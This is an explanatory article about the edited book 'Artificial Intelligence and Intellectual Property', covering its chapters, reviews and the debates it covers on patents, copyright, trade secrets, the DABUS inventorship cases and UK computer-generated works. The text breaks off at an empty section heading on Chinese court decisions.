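# "Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property", edited by Jyh-An Lee, Reto Hilty and Kung-Chung Liu

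## What is the book, who made it and how was it received?

*Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* is a collection of essays on how the law should treat artificial intelligence (AI), what AI produces and the data AI needs. Oxford University Press published it in early 2021. Its field is intellectual property (IP), meaning legal rights over intangible things such as inventions, creative works and brands. Three law professors, Jyh-An Lee, Reto Hilty and Kung-Chung Liu, edited the volume and wrote its introduction. Twenty-five people, including the editors, wrote the nineteen chapters. Most are legal scholars, but the group also includes an engineer, two doctors and a senior official of China's patent office.

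Much of the book depends on distinguishing the AI tool from its output, because a law can protect one without protecting the other. The tool is the model, the software and the training data. The output is whatever the tool produces, such as a news report, a picture or a design for a machine part.

### The rights at issue

A patent is an exclusive right that lets its owner stop others from using an invention, normally for twenty years from the application. In return, the applicant must publish how the invention works. The invention must be new and involve an inventive step, which means it must not be obvious to a "person having ordinary skill in the art" (PHOSITA), an imagined expert in the field. AI complicates this test because an expert with a good AI tool will find more things obvious.

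Copyright arises without an application when an author creates a work, which can be a computer program. It stops others from copying the author's expression but leaves them free to use the facts and ideas. The main condition is originality, which courts usually tie to a human author's skill or creative choices, so a picture that no human composed does not easily meet it.

Trade secret law protects valuable information for as long as its holder keeps it secret. A company can protect the inner settings of a trained model this way without disclosing them. But a competitor who works out the same information independently is free to use it.

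A 1996 European Union directive also gives whoever invests substantially in making a database a fifteen-year right to stop others from extracting its contents, even if nothing in it is original. Lawyers call this the sui generis database right, from the Latin for "of its own kind", and most of the world lacks it. It matters for AI because developers train their systems on large collections of data, which often belong to someone else.

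### Machine learning, as the first chapter explains it

The AI in the book is mostly machine learning, in which a program works out its rules from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Anthony Man-Cho So, an engineering professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, explains it in the opening chapter. He divides the subject into three types, according to a review in *GRUR International* by Péter Mezei (2021) of the University of Szeged.

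In supervised learning, a program learns from examples paired with the right answers. People first prepare the training data, then define what the program should predict and what counts as a mistake, and then apply an algorithm that adjusts the model until its predictions fit the answers. For example, a program that sorts photographs of moles into harmless and dangerous needs photographs that doctors have already labelled.

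In unsupervised learning, the program looks for structure in the data without being given the answers. The two forms So discusses are clustering, which puts similar items into groups, and generative modelling, which captures the pattern of the data well enough to produce new examples. Today's text and image generators are generative models.

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns through reward. It tries an action, receives a good or bad result and adjusts what it does next. The World Economic Forum (2020) compares this to human trial and error. It gives the example of DeepMind, a company that trained programs to play Atari games and then built AlphaGo, which beat a top professional at the board game Go by four games to one.

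Lawyers are the intended readers of all this, and they most need So's account of what humans contribute. People choose the data, label it, set the goal or the reward and pick the algorithm. WIPO's *What is AI?*, a guide from the UN's intellectual property agency, explains that in a neural network, the most common kind of model, a programmer also fixes the architecture before training starts. The weights, the numbers that link the network's units, then change as the network learns, and nobody writes them by hand. The human contribution is therefore large, but most of it comes before any particular output exists. Whether it is enough to make someone the author or inventor of that output is a legal question rather than a technical one.

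Nataliia Kozlova (2021), in *Intellectual property law*, a review for the *Digital Law Journal*, reports that So also asks whether algorithms can think or create independently. One of his examples is a recruiting program at Amazon. He concludes that it would be somewhat premature to call such programs artificial intelligence, though he was judging the systems of 2019 and 2020.

Besides contributing his own chapter, So helped the other contributors get the technical side right, according to CUHK LAW's *Prof. Jyh-An LEE's co-edited book, Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property*, a notice from Lee's faculty. Four of the contributors, Hilty, Jörg Hoffmann, Stefan Scheuerer and Peter Slowinski, had already helped write a question-and-answer paper on machine learning for IP lawyers, Drexl, Hilty and colleagues' *Technical Aspects of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Their group at the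 Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in Munich published it in October 2019 because they thought lawyers were often confused about the technology.

The second chapter, by Ivan Khoo Yi and Andrew Fang, both doctors in Singapore, covers what AI in healthcare means for hospitals, patients, drug makers, insurers, employers and policymakers. Elisabeth Kasznar Fekete (2023), in *The Trademark Reporter*, lists the risks they discuss, including distribution shift (real patients differ from those in the training data), insensitivity to impact (the program gives a trivial error and a fatal one the same weight), decisions that nobody can explain, cybercrime and the lack of a fail-safe. None of the reviewers reports a conclusion about IP from this chapter, which seems to be included as a worked example of AI in business.

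### From a conference to a book

The book began as a conference on 28 and 29 November 2019 at Singapore Management University's law school, which organised it with the Chinese University of Hong Kong's law faculty and the Max Planck Institute. In their synopsis on Singapore Management University's website, the organisers wrote that scholars had studied particular points where AI meets IP but that there was little discussion of the subject as a whole. They wrote that they intended to fill this gap. The publisher's description of the book repeats much of the synopsis word for word.

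Twenty-three of the twenty-five contributors appear in Singapore Management University's *Artificial Intelligence & Intellectual Property Conference* (2019), a booklet of speakers' and chairs' biographies. The other two are Conrado Freitas, who wrote with a conference participant, and Andres Guadamuz, whose chapter updates a well-known 2017 article. The writing took place mostly in 2020; the website infojustice lists a version of Benjamin Sobel's chapter dated 19 August of that year. ChatGPT came out more than two years later, in November 2022.

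The editors have different specialisms. Lee, then an associate professor in Hong Kong, had practised law in Taiwan and led the legal work there of Creative Commons, which writes free copyright licences. His doctoral thesis at Stanford was about nonprofit organisations and shared intellectual resources, and he has published widely on Chinese internet and IP law. Hilty directs the Max Planck Institute and works on IP, competition law and how new business models affect both. Liu founded the centre for Asian IP research at Singapore Management University and works on the overlap of IP with antitrust and communications law, mainly in greater China. According to the university's computing school, he said at the conference that AI had gone "from being technology-driven to becoming data-driven". The book's sixth part, on data, follows from that view.

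The three editors had also worked together before. According to Lee's CV, Hilty and Liu had edited volumes on compulsory licensing (2015), payment of copyright owners (2017) and patents in technical standards (2020), each with a chapter that Lee wrote or co-wrote. The AI book effectively continues that series, with Lee now as an editor.

| Part | Chapters | Authors | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Technology, Business, and Basics of AI | 1–3 | So; Khoo Yi and Fang; Hilty, Hoffmann and Scheuerer | Machine learning; healthcare; whether theories of IP justify rights in AI |
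| II. AI and Patent Law | 4–6 | Zingg; Nakayama; Ali | Patents on basic AI techniques; patentability in Japan; blockchain and AI in patent applications |
| III. AI and Copyright Law | 7–10 | Guadamuz; Lee; He; Sobel | Originality of AI output; computer-generated works in UK law; data analysis in China; training data |
| IV. AI and IP Administration | 11–13 | J. Liu and M. Liu; Moerland and Freitas; Seng | Patent examination in China; trade mark assessment; automated detection of infringement |
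| V. Legal Aspects of Software | 14–15 | Chen; Slowinski | Protection for software that learns |
| VI. Protection of and Access to Data | 16–17 | K.-C. Liu and Zheng; Leistner | Data in general; data in EU law |
| VII. The Bigger Picture | 18–19 | Kamperman Sanders; Mik | Competition policy; legal personhood |

### What the editors set out to cover

The editors call their introduction a "Roadmap". Kasznar Fekete draws three themes from it: AI makes people more innovative and helps them create things that IP protects; AI also does harm, for example by making counterfeits easier to spread; and the law needs solutions where it has no specific rules for AI. These themes would suit almost any book on law and technology. They also leave out a theme that is clearer in Mezei's account, whether AI needs new exclusive rights at all. Hilty, Hoffmann and Scheuerer doubt that most applications do.

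The editors write that the book "might have distinctly Asian and European touches" but that they want to explain challenges "faced by every jurisdiction". The word "touches" understates the regional focus. Five of the nineteen chapter titles name a country, a region or a national statute, and all five are Asian or European: two on China and one each on Japan, the UK and the EU. Anselm Kamperman Sanders's chapter on competition is also largely about EU policy. Readers have to judge chapter by chapter whether the rest applies to other countries. Mezei thinks at least Tianxiang He's proposal for China, a partly open copyright exception for data analysis, is just as relevant elsewhere.

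The United States, India, Singapore and Taiwan have no chapters of their own, although the organisers named all four in the conference synopsis. The book covers American law through Raphael Zingg's statistics on inventions patented in all of Europe, Japan and the US, and through Slowinski's discussion of mainly American patent cases. The publisher also advertised coverage of Australia, in selling points that Juris Diversitas' *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (2021) reprints. The only Australian material that the reviewers describe is the trade mark office's software, one of several systems that Anke Moerland and Freitas examined. The lack of a US chapter has become a bigger weakness over time, since so much of the later litigation over training data has been in US courts.

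The book has no chapter on trade secrets, which is odd because two of its chapters are about protecting software. Kasznar Fekete notes that Hao-Yun Chen and Slowinski, who each wrote one of those chapters, both suggest that secrecy may sometimes serve AI developers better than copyright. The editors probably left the topic out because Liu and Hilty edited a separate volume on trade secrets in Asia, also published in 2021.

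### Reception

Five reviews appeared between 2021 and 2024. All are favourable, and four contain almost no criticism. The reviews are mostly summary, so they have few judgements.

The endorsements the publisher collected should not count as reviews. The bookseller Schweitzer's page for *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (2021) has four of them, two from people with ties to the project. David Llewelyn was deputy dean of the law school that hosted the conference, and his biography is in the conference booklet. Wolfgang Zankl heads a Vienna research centre, and Lee, one of the book's editors, sat on its advisory board. Robert Merges of Berkeley, who has no visible tie to the project, called the book "the single essential volume to appear so far" in the field.

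The publisher and two of the organising universities also present it as the first comprehensive book on the subject, and Kozlova repeats this as its main merit. It may well be the first such book, but a long study of AI and IP had already come out in Brussels in 2020. A later Cambridge University Press chapter, *Artificial intelligence and intellectual property law*, cites both the book and the study in its first footnote.

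Kozlova, a professor of civil law in Moscow, goes through all nineteen chapters and disputes nothing. She gives her own opinions at the beginning and the end, where she says that the structure is clear, that the mix of Asian and European institutions is an advantage, and that students and practising lawyers should read the book.

Mezei is more willing to take sides, but he always sides with the contributors. He opens with recent rulings on AI output in several countries to show that the questions are no longer theoretical. He thinks Hilty, Hoffmann and Scheuerer are right about exclusive rights, calls Feroz Ali's chapter on blockchain and patents brilliant, and fully agrees with Eliza Mik's case against legal personhood. Readers learn which arguments one copyright specialist accepts, but less about where those arguments are weak. The review also has a less obvious connection to the book,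 since *GRUR International* uses a contact address at the Max Planck Institute, which Hilty directs, though this is not evidence of favour.

Elena Rojas Romero and Javier Vera Roa of the Spanish patent office reviewed the book for the journal *Economía Industrial*, in a review that also takes the book's title. Rojas Romero and Vera Roa (2024) praise its practical focus and its attention to countries outside the West, with China as their example, and credit it with anticipating problems that have since reached the courts. Their account is a little generous, because they say the book deals with industrial design but no chapter is about design.

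Kasznar Fekete, writing after the release of ChatGPT, holds that the book "remains current because the concepts discussed are still relevant", but she does not test any chapter against the new systems. Her claim is plausible for the legal concepts, because originality, inventive step and the database right did not change when chatbots arrived, and So's chapter already covered generative modelling. It is much harder to accept for the descriptive chapters. Moerland and Freitas, for example, were describing the software of their day when they found that trade mark offices used AI only for simple tasks such as image search.

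The remaining review, *Rethinking Exclusivity* (2024), is a five-page piece in the *International Journal of Law and Information Technology*. In the abstract, the reviewer judges the book "quite successful on all accounts" given how difficult the project was, and finds that it holds together as a single story. The abstract also mentions brief comments on the "persuasiveness, strengths, and limits" of a few patent and copyright arguments that support two of the book's main conclusions. No other reviewer sets out to discuss where the contributors' arguments fall short.

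## Do the contributors think AI needs patents, copyright or legal personhood?

Most contributors who address this question see little need for new rights. Hilty, Hoffmann and Scheuerer make the most general argument in the third chapter, where they ask whether the usual justifications for IP apply to AI.

### What would justify an exclusive right?

In a draft of their chapter, *Intellectual Property Justification for Artificial Intelligence*, Hilty, Hoffmann and Scheuerer (2020) divide the justifications for intellectual property into moral (or "deontological") ones, which concern what a creator deserves, and economic ones, which concern what society gains.

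There are three moral theories for justifying intellectual property. Under the labour theory, people own what they have worked to produce. Under the personality theory, the law protects a creation because it expresses its maker. The reward theory treats the right as a fair reward for enriching society. In a summary on Oxford's law faculty blog, Hilty and two colleagues observe that all these theories are about humans. They accept that people still do much of the work in AI, but argue that the moral justification for protection fails once human guidance falls below a critical level. That level depends heavily on the case, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property Law* (2021), a position statement that all three signed with others at the Max Planck Institute.

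Hilty and his co-authors doubt that the rights in a program carry over to whatever it later produces, as a defender of protection could argue. Protection for the original program may lack a justification, and the human connection grows weaker with each further output. It is hard to argue that a programmer who worked on a model by setting up its training run has also worked on the millionth picture it generates.

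They also consider whether protecting AI output would harm human creators. They answer that buyers may pay more for human work, and that anything beyond this is a matter for democratic debate. This seems to me too quick an answer to the economic worry, because buyers can pay more for human work only if they can tell which work is human.

The economic argument for exclusive rights is that inventions and creative works are costly to make and cheap to copy, so copiers can undersell the makers. Firms that expect this will invest too little, which economists call a market failure. An exclusive right corrects the failure by keeping copiers out of the market. But if something else already stops them, the right raises prices and hinders later inventors without adding any incentive to invest.

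Hilty and colleagues find no market failure in AI tools, because competitors cannot easily copy them. Developers hold training data that nobody else has and employ people with scarce expertise. Many trained models are hard for outsiders to understand. Customers also tend to need a continuing service, with new data and retraining, which a copier cannot supply. Hilty and colleagues add that patents are not needed to encourage disclosure either, because AI developers already share so much of their work.

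Those last two points are hard to reconcile. If developers protect their investment through secrecy, they are not sharing what matters most, and there is again a case for rewarding disclosure. The authors could answer that firms publish their methods and keep only their data secret, but much would still be hidden. They also concede that firms can use exclusive control of data to shut out competitors, so a market without IP rights in AI tools is not necessarily open.

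AI outputs are different, presumably because anyone can copy a picture or a drug formula once it is on the market. The main argument for protecting them is that a firm may spend heavily on an AI-driven research project and lose the return to a copier, whether or not a human invented the result. Hilty and his co-authors take this argument seriously, but they say someone has to show that the firm really made the investment and that firms would invest less without protection. They expect AI to have made creating things generally cheaper, though they accept that some AI-driven projects remain expensive and labour-intensive.

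The chapter concludes that "most AI applications lack a theoretical justification for creating exclusive rights" (p. 71, quoted by Mezei). In the summary, the authors had written that protection for outputs "may be justified". By April 2021 they had signed the Max Planck statement, which, on current knowledge, rejects a new right for AI output and puts the burden of proof on supporters of such a right. The two positions are compatible, since the authors ask for evidence in both, but the later one is firmer.

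Ichiro Nakayama, who wrote the book's chapter on Japan, has since set out a related argument about scarcity in *AIと特許法をめぐる9つの論点* ("Nine issues in AI and patent law"; Nakayama 2026). The argument is that patents exist to prevent a shortage of inventions, and there is no shortage to prevent if AI can generate inventions without limit. He also reports the replies that AI research needs large investments, that countries compete for it, and that patents encourage firms to publish. The scarcity argument is persuasive for ideas that cost almost nothing to generate, but weaker for a drug, where generating the candidate molecule is only the start of the expense.

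### Patents that offices already grant

Whether or not AI needs patents, companies take out many of them. Raphael Zingg counts "triadic" patents, those sought for the same invention in Europe, the US and Japan. Kasznar Fekete reports that Zingg's tables show AI patenting rising and break down the triadic patents by country. Filing at three offices is expensive, so a triadic count picks out inventions that their owners thought valuable, but it misses anything patented only in China.

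That gap matters more now than it did in 2021. In *Owning the Intelligence*, Santarlasci, Rungi and colleagues (2025) found that the United States and China dominated AI patents from 2010 to 2023, with China ahead in volume and the United States in citations. Worldwide grants of AI patents have since passed 100,000 for the first time, according to the data firm IFI Claims' annual survey, reported by Esfandiari (2026) in *Global AI Patent Grants Top 100,000 for First Time*.

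These numbers do not refute Hilty, Hoffmann and Scheuerer, because a firm may patent something it would have built anyway, for example to strengthen its negotiating position if a rival sues. Zingg also discusses patent trolls, companies that collect patents only to earn money from infringement claims. According to Kozlova, he concludes that patent standards need to change. Scherer (2026) reports in *Foundational AI patent commons may add fuel to race for market leadership* that Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Genentech and IBM now share foundational AI patents to reduce disputes and speed up development. This suggests that these firms value freedom from lawsuits more than exclusivity over basic techniques, although they did take out the patents first.

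Most AI patents probably do not cover basic techniques. Nakayama reports that applicants in Japan filed about 2,400 applications for core AI techniques in 2023 and 9,048 for uses of AI in fields such as image processing, robotics and diagnosis. Core filings have levelled off, while filings for uses keep growing. European law also excludes mathematical models and computer programs as such from patenting, so the Max Planck statement holds that an applicant can patent an algorithm or model only as part of a specific technical application. The signatories want examiners to apply this rule properly so that everyone can use the basic building blocks.

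The chapter on China, by Jianchen Liu and Ming Liu, discusses eligibility from the patent office's perspective. Kozlova describes it as a practical study of the Chinese examination guidelines and recommends comparing it with Nakayama's more theoretical chapter. Mezei adds that it covers the substance of the rules and the procedure. It is useful mainly as a record of how examiners handled AI applications around 2020.

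Feroz Ali's chapter is about how the patent system operates. He describes how inventors once submitted physical models and later written descriptions, and he predicts that blockchain (a shared, tamper-resistant digital record) and AI will lead to a new digital form of application. According to Kasznar Fekete, Ali also discusses examination by machine and a more decentralised patent system. Even if he is right and examination becomes faster, we would still have to decide which inventions deserve a patent.

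### A skilled person with AI

In his chapter, Nakayama addresses that question through inventive step. According to Kasznar Fekete's summary, his point is that AI makes inventing easier and so raises the level an invention must reach. In his 2026 article, Nakayama discusses an example of this from the Japanese patent office's handbook.

Suppose a company applies to patent a device that estimates a patient's risk of cancer. The device measures markers in the blood and feeds the readings into a trained model, which gives a score. Doctors already estimate the risk from the same markers. The skilled person, an imagined expert in the field, knows this and knows that AI can judge the likelihood of disease. Using a model to do the doctors' task is therefore obvious, so the device lacks inventive step. It is enough for the patent office that the technique is well known, regardless of how many cancer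 specialists use it. Nakayama infers that the skilled person can now use AI in most fields much as they use a computer.

A harder case involves choosing among many possibilities. In 2018 Japan's Intellectual Property High Court considered an earlier publication whose general chemical formula covered more than 20 million options, including the one that distinguished a patented invention. The court held that the publication did not disclose that option as a concrete technical idea, because a skilled person had no particular reason to pick it. The publication therefore could not count against the patent. Several Japanese commentators have said that the court's approach may need another look, because a program may be able to screen all 20 million options, which are too many for a chemist.

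The higher standard fits the economic argument against new rights, because society does not need to offer a patent to get an invention that an ordinary expert with an ordinary AI tool would easily reach. But the standard is hard to apply. The Max Planck statement points out that an examiner can hardly know which training data the imagined expert would have had or chosen. Nakayama warns that examiners could refuse deserving inventions if they relied on what AI can do in general, and he wants them to cite actual uses of AI in the field. The question was still open in Japan in September 2025, according to *Japan's AI inventorship bar leaves inventive step issues unsettled* (Sekiguchi, 2025).

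A more capable expert could also make one patent requirement easier to meet, because an application has to give enough detail for an expert to carry out the invention. When AI has predicted what a new compound will do, the Japanese patent office normally asks for experimental results as well. Nakayama suggests that the prediction alone might be enough in future if AI becomes reliable enough, though many people he cites would still require experimental results.

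### Software that learns, and trade secrets

Hao-Yun Chen asks whether copyright should cover "software 2.0", meaning programs that learn their behaviour from data. Kozlova notes that such a program can keep changing itself as long as it has data.

This makes copyright a poor fit, as the Max Planck statement explains in terms of EU law. Copyright in a program does not extend to the ideas behind it. A trained model is largely a mathematical function, so the signatories think it probably does not count as a "computer program". Even if a developer could express the model as code, it would be hard to say who wrote it or when the copyright began. According to Mezei, Chen sees no convincing need for another layer of copyright for what these programs produce.

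Slowinski examines the existing rights one at a time. According to Mezei, he concludes that they matter only at an abstract level and that the cases, mostly American patent cases, practically rule out patents on AI models. There are nonetheless 100,000 AI patents, probably because a company can patent a particular use of a model much more easily than the model itself. The Max Planck signatories think the sui generis database right does not cover a model's weights either, because the weights carry no useful information once separated from the model.

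A developer is then left with secrecy. Kasznar Fekete notes that Chen and Slowinski both think secrecy is sometimes the better protection anyway. A trade secret does not need a human author, an application or an inventive step, and it can cover the weights, the training method and the data together. A company that sells access to a model over the internet never has to hand over the weights. The Max Planck signatories go further and think secrecy, unfair competition law, contracts and technical barriers already protect algorithms, models and weights sufficiently.

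Secrecy has drawbacks for others, because a trade secret can last indefinitely and, unlike a patent, discloses nothing to the public. The same statement warns companies against using secrecy or contracts to get around decisions to leave something free. It also says that under the EU directive on trade secrets, a model trained on unlawfully obtained secret data probably becomes an "infringing good", even if selling it would reveal none of the data. The signatories think this result would hold back useful AI, and point out that Japanese government guidelines rule it out. A developer who wants to publish a model's weights can't keep them secret and has to rely on licence terms instead.

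### Legal personhood and the DABUS cases

In the last chapter, Eliza Mik rejects legal personhood for AI, which might allow an AI to own its inventions. In the passage that Mezei quotes, she argues that the law has never granted personhood because of autonomy, creativity, consciousness or intelligence. Companies, for example, are legal persons but have no minds. So an AI's inventions, however brilliant, would not entitle it to personhood.

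This argument works against anyone who infers an AI's legal status from its abilities, but it does not rule out a practical case for personhood. Legislators made companies legal persons because it was useful, and they could do the same for AI if that solved some problem of ownership or liability. Mik's closing claim that "AIs are tools which are no different from hammers" is less convincing, though her legal argument does not depend on it. A carpenter decides where each nail goes, but someone using AI may leave it to find the whole solution.

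The best test of Mik's view is the litigation over DABUS, an AI system that the computer scientist Stephen Thaler built and named as the inventor in patent applications around the world. In 2021 the English Court of Appeal was willing to assume that DABUS had created the inventions, but it still ruled against Thaler. "Machines are not persons", it held, as quoted in *Synthetic brain, public domain?* (Clark and Gobac, 2022). This is very close to Mik's point, because the court found the machine's creativity irrelevant. The UK Supreme Court later agreed unanimously that only people can be inventors, according to Managing IP's *AI can't invent, UK Supreme Court rules*.

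Other courts and patent offices have refused to recognise AI as an inventor because it cannot hold rights. Nakayama explains that the Japanese courts required an inventor who can own things, because under Japanese law the inventor is the first owner of the right to a patent. India's patent office took the same view and also found Thaler's food container obvious, according to IP Helpdesk's *India’s Patent Office Rejects AI as Inventor in Landmark DABUS Decision* (2026). Thaler has appealed to the Delhi High Court, according to Intepat's *USPTO AI-Assisted Inventorship Guidance vs India’s DABUS Position* (2026).

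The Artificial Inventor Project, which presents Thaler's side, lists patent grants in South Africa, Germany and Switzerland. The German grant is a limited victory because the Federal Patent Court allowed the application with a human named as inventor, described as the person "who prompted the artificial intelligence DABUS to create the invention", according to JD Supra's *AI Inventorship*. In the United States, the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's patent case, as Managing IP's *SCOTUS rejects plea to review DABUS decision* reports. Canada's Federal Court was due to rule in 2026, though Mondaq's *AI Inventor Coming to Canada* says higher courts may make the final decision.

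| Jurisdiction | Outcome for DABUS | Source |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Patent granted in 2021 | Mezei |
| Germany | Granted with a human named as inventor | JD Supra |
| Switzerland | Granted | The Artificial Inventor Project |
| Australia | A judge accepted DABUS in 2021; the full court reversed this in April 2022 | Clark and Gobac |
| United States | Refused; Supreme Court declined the case in April 2023 | Managing IP |
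| United Kingdom | Refused by the Supreme Court | Managing IP |
| Japan | Refused by courts in 2024 and 2025 | Nakayama |
| European Patent Office | Refusal of a follow-up application upheld in February 2026 | The Artificial Inventor Project |
| India | Refused; appeal pending in August 2026 | Intepat |
| Canada | Refused in June 2025; appeal to the Federal Court | Mondaq |
| South Korea, China, New Zealand, Brazil | Refused; appeals pending | The Artificial Inventor Project |
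| Singapore | Awaiting examination | The Artificial Inventor Project |

The refusals support Mik's account of current law but do not settle what the law should be. Japan's Intellectual Property High Court treated the design of the patent system as a matter of industrial policy. Nakayama notes that the lower court had been more open to reform and had suggested a different length of protection for AI inventions.

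### Inventions that people make with AI

Few applicants want to name an AI as inventor. The more common question is whether a person who relied heavily on AI has done enough to be one. In February 2024 the US Patent and Trademark Office issued guidance that applied a test for joint inventors, under which the person had to have contributed significantly. It withdrew that guidance on 28 November 2025. Nakayama explains that it did so because a test for sharing credit among several people makes no sense for one person using AI, since the AI cannot be a joint inventor. Under the new guidance the ordinary rules apply whether or not anyone used AI. The inventor is the person who conceived the invention, and AI is a tool comparable to laboratory equipment, which is close to Mik's comparison of AI to a hammer.

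Singh, Sareen and Joshi (2026), in *Mapping the global borderlines of AI-assisted inventions*, find that the US, the EU and India all require a human inventor but allow patents for people who contribute to AI-assisted inventions. It is less clear whose contributions qualify. Nakayama discusses a developer who builds an AI for one problem, such as finding a drug for a particular disease. If the AI is like laboratory equipment, the developer did not invent the drug. But the developer may have begun the inventive work by choosing the data and the goal, and Nakayama thinks there is room to count the developer as an inventor.

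Applicants can also easily avoid the rule by naming a human who did not really invent anything. Matulionyte (2025), in *'AI is not an Inventor'*, lists the checking of inventorship claims among the gaps the UK ruling exposed. In Japan the problem continues after the patent is granted, because only the true owner can ask the office to cancel a patent on the ground that the applicant had no right to the invention, and an invention with no human inventor has no true owner. The High Court replied that examiners can refuse such applications and that anyone sued for infringement can raise the defect. Nakayama is doubtful, because examiners will rarely find out, and a successful defence in one lawsuit leaves the patent in force against everybody else.

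## What does Jyh-An Lee argue about works that have no human author?

Although patent offices refuse inventions that have no human inventor, UK copyright law has had a rule for works with no human author since 1988. Lee's chapter is about that rule. He seems to have come to it through Hong Kong's similar rule. His CV lists talks on AI and Hong Kong copyright law in 2018 and 2019, and he titled his talk at the Singapore conference "Commonwealth Approach to Computer-Generated Works".

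### The rule and the chapter

Section 178 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 (CDPA) defines a computer-generated work as one "generated by computer in circumstances such that there is no human author". If the work is literary, dramatic, musical or artistic, the person who undertook "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" is treated as its author under section 9(3). The deemed author can sell and license the work but has no moral rights, such as the right to be named.

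Lord Young, the minister who took the bill through Parliament, called it the first copyright legislation anywhere to deal specifically with AI. According to the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he wanted people to invest in AI with confidence. The government had in mind outputs such as weather maps, statistical data and the answers of expert systems, which were costly to produce in the 1980s and did not clearly qualify for copyright.

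Mezei gives the fullest account of Lee's discussion of this rule. Lee examines originality and authorship, the usual conditions for copyright, under the CDPA. He also raises open questions about why the law should protect such works and points out doctrinal fallacies in the idea of AI authorship. Mezei does not say whether Lee thinks the rule should be kept.

In *Copyright in AI-generated works*, Matulionyte and Lee (2022) cite Lee's chapter on the difference between authorial works, which the law protects because of the author's creativity, and "entrepreneurial" works such as sound recordings and broadcasts, which it protects to reward investment. They also cite it for the point that the people who train a model, supply its data or operate it can be essential to the output. Each point bears on one of the two main difficulties with section 9(3), but neither shows that Lee supports or opposes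 the rule.

### How can an authorless work be original?

In *THJ v Sheridan* (2023), a dispute over the screen displays of financial software, the Court of Appeal held that an original work must be its author's own intellectual creation and reflect the author's personality and creative choices. It is hard to see how a work with no human author could pass this test. The UK Government calls this an apparent contradiction but doubts that a court would find section 9(3) to have no effect, since Parliament clearly meant it to have one.

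Goold (2021), in *The Curious Case of Computer-Generated Works*, turns the contradiction into a dilemma. If a computer-generated work must be original, some person must have supplied the originality. That person is a human author with ordinary copyright, so section 9(3) adds nothing. If the work need not be original, the section gives exclusive rights over material that would otherwise be free for everyone, and its supporters have said very little about why.

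Goold thinks the text of the Act favours the reading that requires originality. He also relies on a 1986 white paper in which the government said that a work made without human skill and effort does not warrant copyright. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the government also recommended in that paper against a special provision for computer-generated works, and Parliament evidently departed from that approach when it enacted one two years later.

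The contradiction was also less sharp in 1988, when British courts asked whether a work was the product of enough skill, labour and judgment. Someone who spent months preparing a program to draw weather maps might have met that test through effort. When Goold wrote, it was unclear whether the UK would return to that test after leaving the EU. The court in *THJ* kept the stricter test, which makes Goold's dilemma harder to escape.

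One solution is to treat computer-generated works as entrepreneurial works, which need no originality, and Matulionyte and Lee note that several scholars do so. This would settle where the rule belongs in the Act, but not whether anyone needs the protection. It would also fit poorly with section 9(3), which is about literary and artistic works, not recordings or broadcasts. Blaszczyk (2023), in *Contradictions of computer generated works protection*, concludes that protecting these works made the UK statute inconsistent and its doctrine incoherent. In the US and the EU, a picture that no human created has no copyright.

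### Guadamuz's defence of the rule

The reviewers differ on what Andres Guadamuz argues in *Do androids dream of electric copyright?*, the chapter before Lee's. Mezei writes that Guadamuz argues the UK rule is the way forward. According to Kasznar Fekete, Guadamuz says that a computer-generated work in the UK lacks creative input and so "would fall outside" the creativity and originality requirements. That sounds as if such works have no protection.

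Guadamuz's submission to WIPO, *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on IP Policy*, supports Mezei. In it, Guadamuz calls the UK model "the most efficient" and describes section 9(3) as an exception to the creativity and originality requirements. Works covered by that section therefore get protection without having to meet the requirements, which is probably what Kasznar Fekete meant. As evidence, Guadamuz cites Lord Beaverbrook, who explained in the House of Lords in 1988 that these works carry no moral rights because the person making the arrangements "will not himself have made any personal, creative effort".

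But elsewhere in the same submission, Guadamuz says that each work must still meet the local standard of originality, judged case by case. He gives the example of someone who types an opening sentence into GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI, and presses a button to get a passage back. He thinks that passage would not be protected. This is hard to reconcile with calling the rule an exception to originality, and he ends up holding both positions in Goold's dilemma.

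His practical arguments are better. Stock photographers and composers of jingles may go out of business if they have to compete with AI works that anyone can use for free. And since nobody registers copyright in most countries, it will become harder to know whether a given song has an owner. But copyright in AI output would not end the competition from AI works, because people who couldn't copy a particular AI jingle could still generate another one for almost nothing.

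In TechnoLlama's *folkRNN, also known as Bot Dylan*, a post on his own blog, he also accepts that a separate new right, similar to the EU database right, could work instead. More recently, in *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright*, he finds an emerging consensus across China, the UK and the US that purely autonomous output has no copyright, while works with enough human creative intervention may have it. This differs from his earlier hope that other countries would adopt section 9(3).

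### Who made the arrangements?

British courts have applied section 9(3) only once, in *Nova Productions v Mazooma Games* (2006). Nova made a coin-operated pool game called Pocket Money, in which a program built each on-screen frame from stored image files. The court had to decide whether the author of those frames was the programmer, Mr Jones, or the player, whose shots affected what appeared. Mr Justice Kitchin held that it was Jones, because he had devised the look of the game, the rules for generating each frame and the program itself. The judge found that the player had contributed no artistic skill or labour and had made none of the arrangements for creating the frames.

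Goold infers from this that the judge, Kitchin, equated making the arrangements with supplying originality. The passage does not quite show that, because Kitchin gives as separate reasons that the player contributed no artistic input and that he had no part in the arrangements.

The case involved no AI, and Matulionyte and Lee give several reasons why it applies poorly to machine learning. Jones wrote every rule that determined a frame, whereas a machine-learning model's behaviour comes from data, and its developers often cannot predict or explain a particular output. The programmer of an AI system also shares the work with the people who supply the data and train the model. A player has no use for a frame of a pool game once the game is over, but a business that generates a picture or an article usually wants to use it commercially.

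Guadamuz would apply the words of the Act to each case. If a programmer starts the program and it makes a picture, the programmer is the author. If someone else acquires the program and runs it, the user is the author. He points to Deep Dream, an image program whose code Google released without claiming the resulting art. But he admits that the line between programmer and user is unclear. Microsoft does not own what people write in Word, yet the makers of *No Man's Sky*, a game that generates new worlds as people play, claim all the rights in it.

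The UK Government now agrees with him about general-purpose AI, saying that the author will usually be the person who entered the prompt. This is sensible for a business that uses a chatbot, but it stretches the word "arrangements", because typing one line is a very small part of what it took to produce the picture.

### What the Chinese courts decided

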